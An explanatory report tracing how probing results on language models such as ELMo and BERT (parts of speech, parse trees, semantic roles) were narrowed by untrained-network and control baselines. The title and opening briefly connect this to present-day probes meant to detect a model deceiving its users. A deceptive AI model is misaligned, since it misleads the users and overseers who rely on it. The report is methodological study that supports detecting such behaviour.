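# Why linguistic probing results were so often overturned, and what that means for probes of deception and values

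## What a probe is and what its score can show

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's activations carry. A researcher runs text through a language model and records its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text, such as which words are nouns, from those numbers alone. Belinkov (2021) traces the idea back to 2015 in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method.

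Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers used probes to argue that language models had learned parts of speech, parse trees, the roles of participants in an event, and facts about the world. Better controls later narrowed many of those conclusions and overturned some. This history still matters because researchers now train the same kind of classifier to catch a model deceiving its users or to identify what it values.

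### How a model turns words into vectors

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. Its predictions are random at first. The training procedure compares each prediction with the word that actually occurred and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. Training includes no explicit information about grammar, such as which words are nouns.

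Networks work on numbers, so the first step is to replace each word with a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Older systems such as GloVe stopped there, with one fixed vector per word, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. Later models pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every word from the previous layer's vectors, mixing in information from the rest of the sentence, so the two senses of "bank" come to have different vectors. The *representation* of a word or sentence at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there.

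Recurrent networks do the mixing by reading one word at a time and keeping a running summary, the hidden state. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, write the simplest version as

$$h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$$

The new state $h_t$ combines the current word's vector, $x_t$, with the previous state, $h_{t-1}$. Training sets the numbers in $W$, $U$ and $b$, and tanh maps every result to a value between −1 and 1. Two refinements, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

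Two models from 2018, ELMo and BERT, became favourite subjects for probes. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes both. The original ELMo joins the outputs of two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, each with two LSTM layers. It was trained on about 800 million words of newswire. BERT is a transformer, a design that computes each word's new vector as a weighted blend of the vectors of the words in the sentence, rather than from a running summary. The network works out the weights afresh for every input. BERT came in versions with 12 and 24 layers. It was trained mainly to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides, on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia.

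### A part-of-speech probe, worked through

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues first train a model on its own task, which in their case is translation. They then run text through the trained model and collect its representations. Finally, they train a classifier on those representations to do a different task. After the first step the model is frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer change. If they could change, the model might learn the new task during the test, and the score would no longer describe what it had learned beforehand.

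Researchers usually take the labels from text that linguists have already annotated. The best-known collection of this kind is the Penn Treebank, which labels newspaper text with 45 different part-of-speech tags. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) includes a sentence from it, and the table gives that sentence's tags in plain words. The last column adds a second kind of annotation, the dependency tree, which is explained later.

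| Word | Part of speech | Parent in the dependency tree |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | adverb | running |
| she | pronoun | running |
| was | verb, past tense | running |
| running | verb, -ing form | none (root of the tree) |
| the | determiner | office |
| office | noun, singular | running |

Each row is one training example for a part-of-speech probe. The input is the vector that represents the word, and the correct answer is the word's tag. The probe doesn't receive the word itself or its neighbours, so any information it uses from context must already be in the vector.

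A linear probe computes $\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$, where $h$ is the representation. The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per tag. Each tag's score is its row multiplied by $h$, plus its entry in $b$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe adds at least one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, it computes $\text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1h))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can express.

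*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), a follow-up by the same translation group, trained a linear probe on 14,498 sentences. Each representation had 4,000 numbers and the English tag set had 42 tags, so the probe had 168,000 weights to learn. It correctly tagged 95.8 percent of the words in 8,172 other sentences.

Whether 95.8 is impressive depends on what one could score without the model. The simplest comparison is the majority-class baseline, which gives every item the most common label. On the six-word sentence above, where every word has a different tag, it would get one word right at best. This baseline is easy to beat. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained probes to sort sentence vectors into eight bands of sentence length. Always choosing the most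 common band scored 20.1 percent, while probes on the larger LSTM vectors scored between 82 and 87 percent.

For parts of speech, the translation group used a stronger baseline: a lookup table, with no neural network, that gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data and gave unknown words the most common tag overall. The table scored 90.1. The meaningful result is therefore the probe's 5.7-point gain over the table, which cut the error rate from 9.9 percent to 4.2. That gain could come from context, which can settle whether "run" is a noun or a verb. It could also come from spelling, because this translation system read its input letter by letter, which could help with words that weren't in the table.

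Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison on the Penn Treebank, using the same type of linear probe throughout. It scored 90.5 on static GloVe vectors, 97.3 on ELMo and 96.7 on the larger BERT. An English tagger can reach about 90 from word identity alone, so only the last few points bear on whether a model has learned anything about grammar in context.

### The grammar that probes look for

*Part of speech* is the grammatical category of a word in its sentence, such as noun, verb or adverb. The other properties this report discusses later concern relations between words.

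A *dependency tree* links every word but one to a parent, the word it depends on grammatically. In the example, "the" depends on "office", "office" depends on "running", and "running" is the root. Researchers have turned this structure into quite different tasks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) had the probe pick each word's parent from all the words in the sentence. Liu and colleagues showed the probe two words and asked whether a link joined them, with as many false pairs as true ones, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Two papers' accuracy scores on dependencies may therefore not be comparable.

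A *semantic role* is the part that someone or something plays in an event. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) uses the sentences "the professor recommended the student" and "the administrator was recommended by the professor". The professor is the agent (the one doing the recommending) in both sentences, but "the professor" is the grammatical subject only in the first. The paper contrasts these with sentences such as "the student recommended the professor", so that the presence of the words "professor" and "recommend" would not help a probe.

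*Coreference* holds between expressions that refer to the same thing, as "the manager" and "she" may do in "The manager said she would resign".

*Subject-verb agreement* is the rule that a verb matches its subject in number. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet", so a system that matched the verb to the last noun it read would choose the wrong verb. Agreement has a practical advantage over the other properties because researchers can test it from a model's own behaviour, without a probe. They can feed in "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is".

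### Belinkov's notation

Belinkov gives the set-up a compact formal description. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, after training on an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$. Its representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to $\hat{z}$, a prediction of the property $z$, and it learns to do so from a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$, which pairs inputs with correct values of $z$. In Belinkov's example $f$ judges whether a text is positive or negative in sentiment, while $g$ reads parts of speech off its middle layers. The score is then

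$$\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$$

The notation is useful mainly because it shows that this number depends on four arguments, though people tend to quote it as if it were a fact about $f$ alone. Published results show how much each argument can matter.

The choice of probe $g$ can change the score substantially. Liu and colleagues trained probes on ELMo to predict the type of phrase three levels above a word in a tree of nested phrases. A linear probe scored 67.5 percent and an MLP probe 78.8, on the same frozen model. The probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$ can change a score by about as much. For an Arabic-to-English translation model, Belinkov and colleagues obtained 80.3 percent on parts of speech with gold-standard tags and 89.6 with tags from an automatic tagger, which supplied about five times as much training text. With the gold-standard tags, changing $f$ to read characters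 instead of whole words raised the score from 80.3 to 93.7. The original training data $\mathcal{D}_O$ also differs between models. ELMo was trained on newswire and BERT on a far larger collection of books and encyclopedia articles, so a difference in their probing scores could come from the model or from the data.

### Decodable, easy to extract, used

Researchers can read a high score as evidence for three claims about the model, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that the property is *decodable*, meaning that some probe can predict it from the representation. A stronger claim is that the property is *easy to extract*, meaning that a simple probe can predict it with a reasonable amount of training data. The strongest is that the model *uses* the property, meaning that removing or changing it inside the model would change the model's output in the expected way.

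Early papers switched between these, often within a paragraph. Belinkov collects their phrases in footnotes. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, wrote that if a classifier can tell a sentence's tense from its vector, the model is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates". "Readable" seems to mean that the information is easy to extract, yet they built their training sets large enough for multi-layer classifiers with many parameters, in case it was hard to extract. Ettinger and colleagues spoke of "extractability" and measured it by accuracy. Belinkov's earlier work with Durrani treated accuracy as "a proxy to the quality of the extracted representations" and, by extension, as a measure of how well the translation system learns the relevant features.

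Hupkes and colleagues drew the strongest conclusion from probe accuracy. They first distinguished between a network "computing certain information" and one "merely keeping track of it". A few sentences later, they dropped the distinction and wrote that high accuracy "indicates that the hypothesised information is indeed computed by the network".

Decodability is the weakest claim a probe can support, and it requires only a score on unseen text that clearly beats a sensible baseline. A written sentence almost fully determines its own parts of speech, so any vector that preserves the sentence also preserves that information. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation keeps all of its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data "can learn any task on top of it". Zhang and Bowman found that parts of speech could be decoded even from an LSTM with random weights, which had not learned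 them. When the probe had plenty of labelled data, this untrained network came within 3 points of their best trained model on part-of-speech tagging.

A low probe score is also hard to interpret. Adi and colleagues started from the premise that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, but they added that it might only fail to encode it "in a useful way". They were right to add this, because a low score may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too weak to extract it, as Liu and colleagues note. On phrase types, Liu and colleagues' MLP probe scored 11 points higher than their linear probe, which seems to have been too weak.

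To show that a property is easy to extract, a researcher has to limit the probe and then check that the limit works. Liu and colleagues chose linear probes for this reason. But a linear probe can still memorise which label goes with each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe learning that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", without using anything the model encodes about how words behave in sentences. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which give every word type a random label, measure how much of this memorising a probe can do. Ease is also a matter of degree, and no particular accuracy marks a property as easy to extract. Belinkov's review therefore accepts relative claims, that one representation makes a property easier to extract than another does, but finds absolute claims about quality hard to support.

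Even a very high probe score cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds, because the probe is trained after the model and its accuracy doesn't depend on the model's outputs. Suppose a probe reads "plural" almost perfectly from the vector for "keys". The model may prefer "are" because of that information, or it may rely on some other cue and carry the noun's number as a by-product. To find out, we have to change the number information inside the model and see whether its preference moves towards "is". Researchers did develop causal tests of this kind.

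Until then, researchers often treated a probe's simplicity as evidence that the model used what the probe found. In a passage that Belinkov quotes, Hupkes and colleagues warn that a complex probe may pick up features that "are not actually used by the network", which implies that a linear probe is safer. There is a decent argument for this, since a network's next layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of the same numbers, and so could read whatever a linear probe can. But this doesn't show that the next layer does read it. A model may also depend on information stored in a form that a linear probe misses. In Belinkov's judgement, early work had "largely taken for granted" that models use what probes find.

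## 2017–2018: Probing sentence vectors and recurrent networks

Many of the first probing studies looked at translation systems. These systems are trained on pairs of sentences in two languages, so any grammar in their representations would be a by-product of learning to translate.

In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight trained an LSTM to translate English into French. Its encoder, the half that reads the English, compresses each sentence into one vector of 1,000 numbers. The researchers trained a linear probe on 9,000 of these vectors to tell active sentences from passive ones. On 1,000 new sentences, the probe scored 92.8 percent, while always answering "active" would have scored 82.8 percent.

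Shi and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that only has to reproduce its input. The probe scored 82.7 on its vectors, no better than giving the same answer every time. They concluded that the translation system stores voice "in an easily accessible way" and the autoencoder doesn't. But the autoencoder could reproduce most sentences almost word for word, so its vectors must have contained the voice in some form. They note that one could regenerate the sentence from the vector and run an ordinary parser on it. The experiment therefore compares how easy voice is to extract, and doesn't show that the autoencoder had lost it.

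Adi and colleagues asked simpler questions about sentence vectors: how long the sentence is, whether it contains a given word, and which of two words comes first. They compared an LSTM autoencoder with a plain average of the word vectors. On word order, the largest LSTM vectors scored 91 percent, against 50 for guessing. The averages scored 70, even though averaging discards word order. To find out why, they gave the probe only the vectors of the two words, without the sentence vector. The score for the averages fell by only about 3 points, so most of their gain over guessing came from general patterns in English word order. The LSTM score fell much further, so the LSTM vectors carried information about the order of the particular sentence.

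The averages also predicted sentence length with up to 65 percent accuracy, and nearly as well after random words replaced the real ones. This is probably because vectors cancel out more as more of them are averaged, so longer sentences get smaller vectors.

Belinkov and colleagues studied single words in languages whose words change form more than English words do. Their Arabic data had 1,969 tags for combinations of features such as gender and number. A probe on an Arabic-to-English translation system predicted these tags with 67.7 percent accuracy when the system took whole words as input and 81.7 percent when it took characters. The encoder's first layer gave better tagging scores than its second, although adding the second layer improved translation. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers mainly represent word structure and higher layers mainly represent meaning.

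Another of their results did not hold up. The paper first reported a score of 43.9 percent for part-of-speech probes on the decoder, the half of the system that writes the translation, and concluded that the decoder learned little about morphology. The revised version reports 86.7 percent, close to the encoder's 89.6, and drops that conclusion. The measurement itself had changed, which is a different problem from overinterpreting a sound measurement.

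### Diagnostic classifiers for arithmetic

Hupkes and colleagues used probes to test which procedure a network follows. They trained a GRU with 15 hidden units to solve expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time. A *recursive* strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished outer results. A *cumulative* strategy keeps one running total and tracks whether the next number should be added or subtracted. Just after the 3, a network using the recursive strategy would hold −1, the value of the inner bracket so far, while one using the cumulative strategy would hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

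They trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each strategy's value at every step. On expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. They concluded that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

Comparing two hypotheses on the same hidden states gives better evidence than one high score. Still, the cumulative probe did badly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, which the cumulative strategy doesn't predict. A running total might also be easier to read from any recurrent network, trained or not, than a value that restarts at each bracket. Ruling that out would require running the same probes on an untrained GRU.

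### Ten tasks and an untrained encoder

Conneau and colleagues included untrained networks in a much larger comparison. They built ten tasks, each with 100,000 training examples, from book sentences of 5 to 28 words. They balanced the classes and, for the tense and number tasks, made sure that no target word appeared in both the training and test sentences.

They compared three encoders. Two were LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions. One of these used the last hidden state as the sentence vector, and the other took the largest value across all words for each position in the vector ("max-pooling"). The third encoder was a convolutional network, which combines words within short sliding windows. They trained each encoder on one of seven tasks: translating into French, German or Finnish, copying the sentence, writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence, or judging whether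 one sentence follows from another. They also ran each encoder with random weights.

The table gives accuracy for the max-pooling LSTM, untrained and after training on French translation, and for a plain average of the word vectors. The probes are MLPs, except on word content, where a linear probe did better.

| What the probe must predict | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Translation LSTM |
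|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six bands | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of main phrases, in 20 classes | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are in reverse order | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
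| Number of the object | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Whether one noun or verb is out of place | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether two joined clauses are in reverse order | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

The encoder trained on translation scored 89.5 percent on tense, where guessing would score 50, but the untrained LSTM scored 89.2. The trained encoder's score is therefore weak evidence that translation teaches an encoder about tense. Most of the untrained LSTM's score seems to come from the word vectors, because their average scored 89.1. In 95 percent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can do well without finding the main verb.

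The untrained LSTM had random weights, but its input was fastText word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a large body of text. Comparing a trained encoder with this baseline therefore measures the effect of training the encoder, but not of training the word vectors.

Conneau and colleagues openly reported the high untrained scores and concluded that the architecture "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations", but they couldn't fully explain the scores. The untrained LSTM reached 73.3 at spotting an out-of-place word, while averaged vectors did little better than chance. The researchers found the untrained LSTM's errors "opaque", and it labelled 83 percent of a sample of sentences as altered when only about half were. In their conclusion, they still credited the LSTM with detecting "semantic acceptability" after training, although translation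 training had not improved its score on this task.

The untrained score also depends on the architecture, so a single score can't serve as the baseline for every model. In predicting a sentence's sequence of main phrases, the convolutional network went from 47.5 percent untrained to 77.6 percent after training on French translation, a gain of 30 points. The max-pooling LSTM started higher, gained 10 points and finished above the convolutional network.

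Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested random encoders on practical tasks such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. Across ten tasks, the best random encoder averaged only 1.7 points below InferSent, an LSTM trained on labelled sentence pairs. The same random encoder slightly beat SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, though SkipThought used older word vectors. Wieting and Kiela concluded that most of the performance came from good word vectors rather than the encoders.

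### Language modelling against other training objectives

Zhang and Bowman compared four training objectives: language modelling, translation into German, predicting neighbouring sentences, and autoencoding. They kept the LSTM design and the type of text as constant as they could. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, except those for translation, which had at most 5 million.

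They probed for parts of speech and for *supertags*. A supertag describes how a word can combine with its neighbours. One supertag, for example, marks a verb that needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. There are 1,327 supertags, and a correct sequence almost determines the sentence's parse.

Language models scored slightly higher than translation models at both training-set sizes where the two could be compared. A bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences scored 96.4 percent on parts of speech and 92.5 percent on supertags. The best translation model, trained on five times as much text, scored 96.0 and 92.2 percent. As Zhang and Bowman point out, the ranking may partly reflect the kind of test, since language modelling and tagging both require a prediction at every word.

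With probes trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM beat every autoencoder on both tasks. The researchers then retrained the probes on 10 percent and 1 percent of the labelled sentences. The table compares the untrained LSTM's first layer with the best layer of the language model trained on 63 million sentences, and with a most-frequent-tag lookup table.

| Task and system | All probe data | 10 percent | 1 percent |
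|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: lookup table | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Parts of speech: untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Parts of speech: language model | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| Supertags: lookup table | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Supertags: untrained LSTM | 85.3 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Supertags: language model | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the language model's lead over the untrained LSTM grew from 3 points to 20 as the probes were given fewer labels to train on. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of labels, the probe was recovering the neighbouring words from the untrained state and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state, and the probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one.

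This supports their explanation, and it also counts in favour of the trained models. If tagging accuracy depended only on knowing the neighbouring words, the untrained LSTM should have tagged best. The trained models tagged better despite preserving less about word identity, so they must have contributed something else. The test was limited, though, because it covered only words occurring between 100 and 1,000 times in the data. That leaves out very common words such as "the" and "to", which are often the best clues to a neighbour's part of speech.

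### Why a random network keeps the neighbouring words

The simple recurrent network from the previous section, in which $W$ multiplies the current word's vector and $U$ the previous state, shows how this can happen. Suppose that $W$ and $U$ keep their random starting values and the constant $b$ is zero. For small numbers, tanh changes its input very little, so one can leave it out and substitute the earlier states one after another:

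$$h_t \approx Wx_t + UWx_{t-1} + U^2Wx_{t-2} + \dots$$

The state is therefore roughly a sum with one term for each word so far. In "to run", the state at "run" contains $Wx_{\text{run}}$ plus $UWx_{\text{to}}$. In "a run", the second term is $UWx_{\text{a}}$ instead. A word has the same vector each time it occurs, even if that vector is random, so each word adds a recognisable term to the state.

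The trace also encodes the word's position. The current word has passed through $W$ alone, the previous word through $W$ and then $U$, and the one before that through $W$ and then $U$ twice, so the same word leaves a different trace at each distance. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the traces overlap little and a probe can respond to each almost separately.

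Repeated multiplication by $U$, together with tanh, can shrink the traces of older words. Zhang and Bowman used LSTMs with small random weights and zero biases, which puts each gate close to one half. About half of the old cell state then survives each step, so the nearest words have the most influence. A second LSTM reads the sentence backwards and supplies information about the words on the right.

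The tanh that the approximation leaves out can also help. Wieting and Kiela cite Cover's 1965 theorem that a linear classifier is more likely to be able to separate classes when the data are mapped nonlinearly into a space with many more dimensions.

The probe therefore receives roughly the same input as a simple tagger, the word and its neighbours in order. From the labelled examples it can learn that "run" is usually a verb after "to" and a noun after "a". The probe has learned this grammar from the labels, while the network has only preserved the words.

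This also explains why the untrained LSTM's accuracy collapses when labels are scarce. The random vectors for "run" and "walk" have nothing in common, so learning about one doesn't help the probe with the other. With 1 percent of the data, many words and combinations in the test sentences never appeared in training. The untrained word vectors alone scored about 79 percent on parts of speech, against 74.5 percent after the LSTM mixed in information about neighbouring words, which was mostly noise with so few labels. A trained language model tends to give similar vectors to words that behave alike, so the probe can apply what it learns about one word to others like it.

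### Which early claims survived

Zhang and Bowman found that probes identified parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second even in untrained LSTMs, by 93.8 percent to 90.3. Belinkov and colleagues had attributed this pattern to different layers representing word structure and meaning. Since the pattern can arise without any training of the network, their claim lost much of its support.

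Training on translation still helped encoders capture syntax, but the advantage was smaller when measured against an untrained network. Shi and colleagues had used autoencoders for comparison, which are a poor lower bound because training one can make grammatical information harder to extract than it is in a random network. Conneau and colleagues tested a last-state LSTM similar in design to Shi's. On the sequence of main phrases, it scored 76.3 percent untrained and 81.6 percent after training on French translation. On tense, it scored 84.9 and 88.1 percent, so translation added 3 to 5 points across the two tasks. Conneau's ten tasks did not include voice, so Shi's original 92.8 percent on voice still lacked an untrained comparison.

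The claim that held up best was that language models learn something about grammatical categories beyond the identity of nearby words. Their lead over untrained networks was modest when the probe had many labeled examples and large when it had few. Most of these papers reported accuracy from probes trained on many examples, which was a poor measure of what the language model's own training had contributed.

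## 2018–2019: The claims that ELMo and BERT had learned syntax

Most early probes predicted one label for a word or a whole sentence. Such labels reveal little about syntax, the way all the words in a sentence fit together. In 2018 and 2019, several groups looked for that structure in ELMo and BERT, which had just greatly improved results on many language-processing tasks.

Researchers concluded that these models had learned much more than parts of speech. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, reported evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". Others reported that BERT's layers follow the same sequence of steps as a traditional language-processing system, and that particular parts of BERT link verbs to their objects.

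### Turning a tree into distances

The structural probe relies on the fact that we can rebuild a tree if we know how many edges separate every pair of words. We do this by joining the pairs that are one edge apart. A model could therefore represent a tree through the distances between its word vectors, without marking any word's parent.

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but it means that the chef was out of food. In the dependency tree, "chef" is one edge from "was", while "store" is four edges away, even though it comes right before "was" in the sentence.

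| Word | Parent in the tree | Edges from "was" | Words away from "was" | Possible coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | none (root) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| chef | was | 1 | 6 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| ran | chef | 2 | 4 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| to | ran | 3 | 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| store | to | 4 | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

The last column shows how vectors can represent this branch of the tree exactly. Every edge has its own axis, and a word has a 1 on the axis of each edge between it and "was". The squared distance between two words is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. "Store" and "chef" differ on three axes, so their squared distance is 3, the same as the number of edges between them.

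Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances fitted the trees better than plain distances did, but they did not establish why. A likely reason is geometric. "Ran" has three neighbours in the tree ("chef", "who" and "to"), each one edge from "ran" and two edges from the others. To match these numbers with plain distances, "ran" would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of its neighbours, which is impossible for three different points. Squared distances can match them if the three neighbours lie in perpendicular directions from "ran".

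A model's real vectors also carry word meaning and much else, so the distances between whole vectors needn't match the tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a matrix $B$ that picks out the relevant part. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the representations of two words, their squared distance after multiplication by $B$ is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

They kept the language model frozen and trained $B$ on sentences from the Penn Treebank, whose trees they knew, to minimise

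$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \Big|$$

Here $d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j)$ is the number of edges between two words in the annotated tree of sentence $\ell$. The inner sum adds the errors over all pairs of words. Dividing by the square of the sentence length, $|s_\ell|^2$, stops long sentences from dominating the total. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

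To get a tree for a new sentence, they predicted the distance between every two words and took the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to link the closest pair, then keep adding the shortest remaining link that doesn't close a loop. The chef sentence has 11 words, so there are 55 possible links, and the tree uses 10 of them.

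The *undirected unlabelled attachment score* (UUAS) is the percentage of the annotated tree's edges that this procedure recovers. It ignores which word in each pair is the parent and how the two are related, and it counts every edge equally. If the procedure joined "was" to "store" instead of "chef" and got everything else right, it would score 90 percent, even though its tree would mean that the store was out of food.

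Distances don't show which of two linked words is the parent, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. This probe uses the squared length of the transformed vector as the predicted depth. The deeper of two linked words is then the child, and the word with the shortest vector is the predicted root.

### What the structural probe recovered

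The table gives results on Penn Treebank test sentences. The correlation column shows how closely the ranking of predicted distances matches the ranking of true distances, with 1 for a perfect match. The last column gives the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
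| Left-to-right chain, joining each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| Average of the sentence's word vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained bidirectional LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

Hewitt and Manning used the baselines to argue that the probe couldn't simply learn to parse from any informative vectors. The context-free vectors are weak evidence for this, because they contain nothing about word order and hardly any probe could build a good tree from them. The untrained LSTM is a better test, because it has the same capacity as an ELMo layer and takes the same word vectors as input. ELMo's first layer scored 17 points higher than the untrained LSTM, which is good evidence that ELMo's training as a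 language model made syntax easier to extract. BERT-large scored nearly 23 points higher than the untrained LSTM, but the comparison didn't include an untrained BERT, so part of that difference could come from the architecture.

The scores for ELMo, BERT and the baselines differ by degree, although Hewitt and Manning's abstract states that suitable transformations exist for ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines". The untrained LSTM yielded 60 percent of the edges, mostly through simple departures from the left-to-right chain, and BERT-large still missed more than one edge in six. The scores are better evidence for approximate trees than for entire ones, because that error rate means about three wrong edges in a 20-word sentence, and Hewitt and Manning didn't report how often a whole tree was correct.

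Hewitt and Manning also varied the number of rows in $B$, which sets how many dimensions the transformed vectors have. ELMo's and BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers, but scores stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows. They found this surprisingly low, and noted "with curiosity" that the three models levelled off at about the same point. This may have more to do with the trees than with the models, because representing a tree of $n$ words exactly takes $n - 1$ dimensions, one for each edge, so a few dozen are enough for most sentences. Even with 64 rows, the probe had more than 65,000 weights to learn, because each row has 1,024.

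Hewitt and Manning suggested that tree distances could explain how models handle subject-verb agreement, since a verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to any noun in between. In the blog post, Hewitt tested the probe on four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe on BERT-large kept the subject and verb close, but it made mistakes no ordinary parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. Hewitt acknowledged that this was not the usual agreement test, because BERT could already see the correct verb. The results are consistent with the explanation, but nobody had changed the distances to see whether BERT's choice of verb would change too.

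The researchers designed their probe to test one strict hypothesis about distances, rather than "some notion of syntactic knowledge broadly construed", and they expected that a deep neural probe would almost certainly parse more accurately. The blog post adds that a probe tests only for syntax in a form it can extract. Critics soon asked how much of the parsing $B$ had learned from the annotated trees, and whether high UUAS on ordinary newspaper sentences required syntax at all.

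### Edge probing: does context add syntax or meaning?

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) compared a much wider range of linguistic properties. Its method, *edge probing*, turns every kind of annotation into the same task, predicting the label for one or two spans of text. For "Atmosphere is always fun", the probe receives the vectors for "atmosphere" and its parent, "fun", and has to identify "atmosphere" as the subject. For semantic roles, it might receive the vectors for "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" and have to identify the ice cream as the thing eaten.

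The probe combines the vectors within each span into one and feeds the result to an MLP. It has no access to the words outside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come from the language model's vectors. The researchers supply the correct spans, so for dependencies the probe only has to classify the relation between a word and its parent, whereas the structural probe has to identify which words are linked.

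As a baseline, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on each model's context-free word vectors. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's answers that are correct and the share of correct answers that it finds. In the "with context" columns, the probe used a learned mixture of the model's layers.

| What the probe must label | ELMo without context | ELMo with context | BERT-large without context | BERT-large with context |
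|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependency relation | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Core semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Other semantic roles, such as purpose and cause | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Coreference in ordinary text | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference that depends on meaning | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
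| Properties of participants, such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Real-world relations, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

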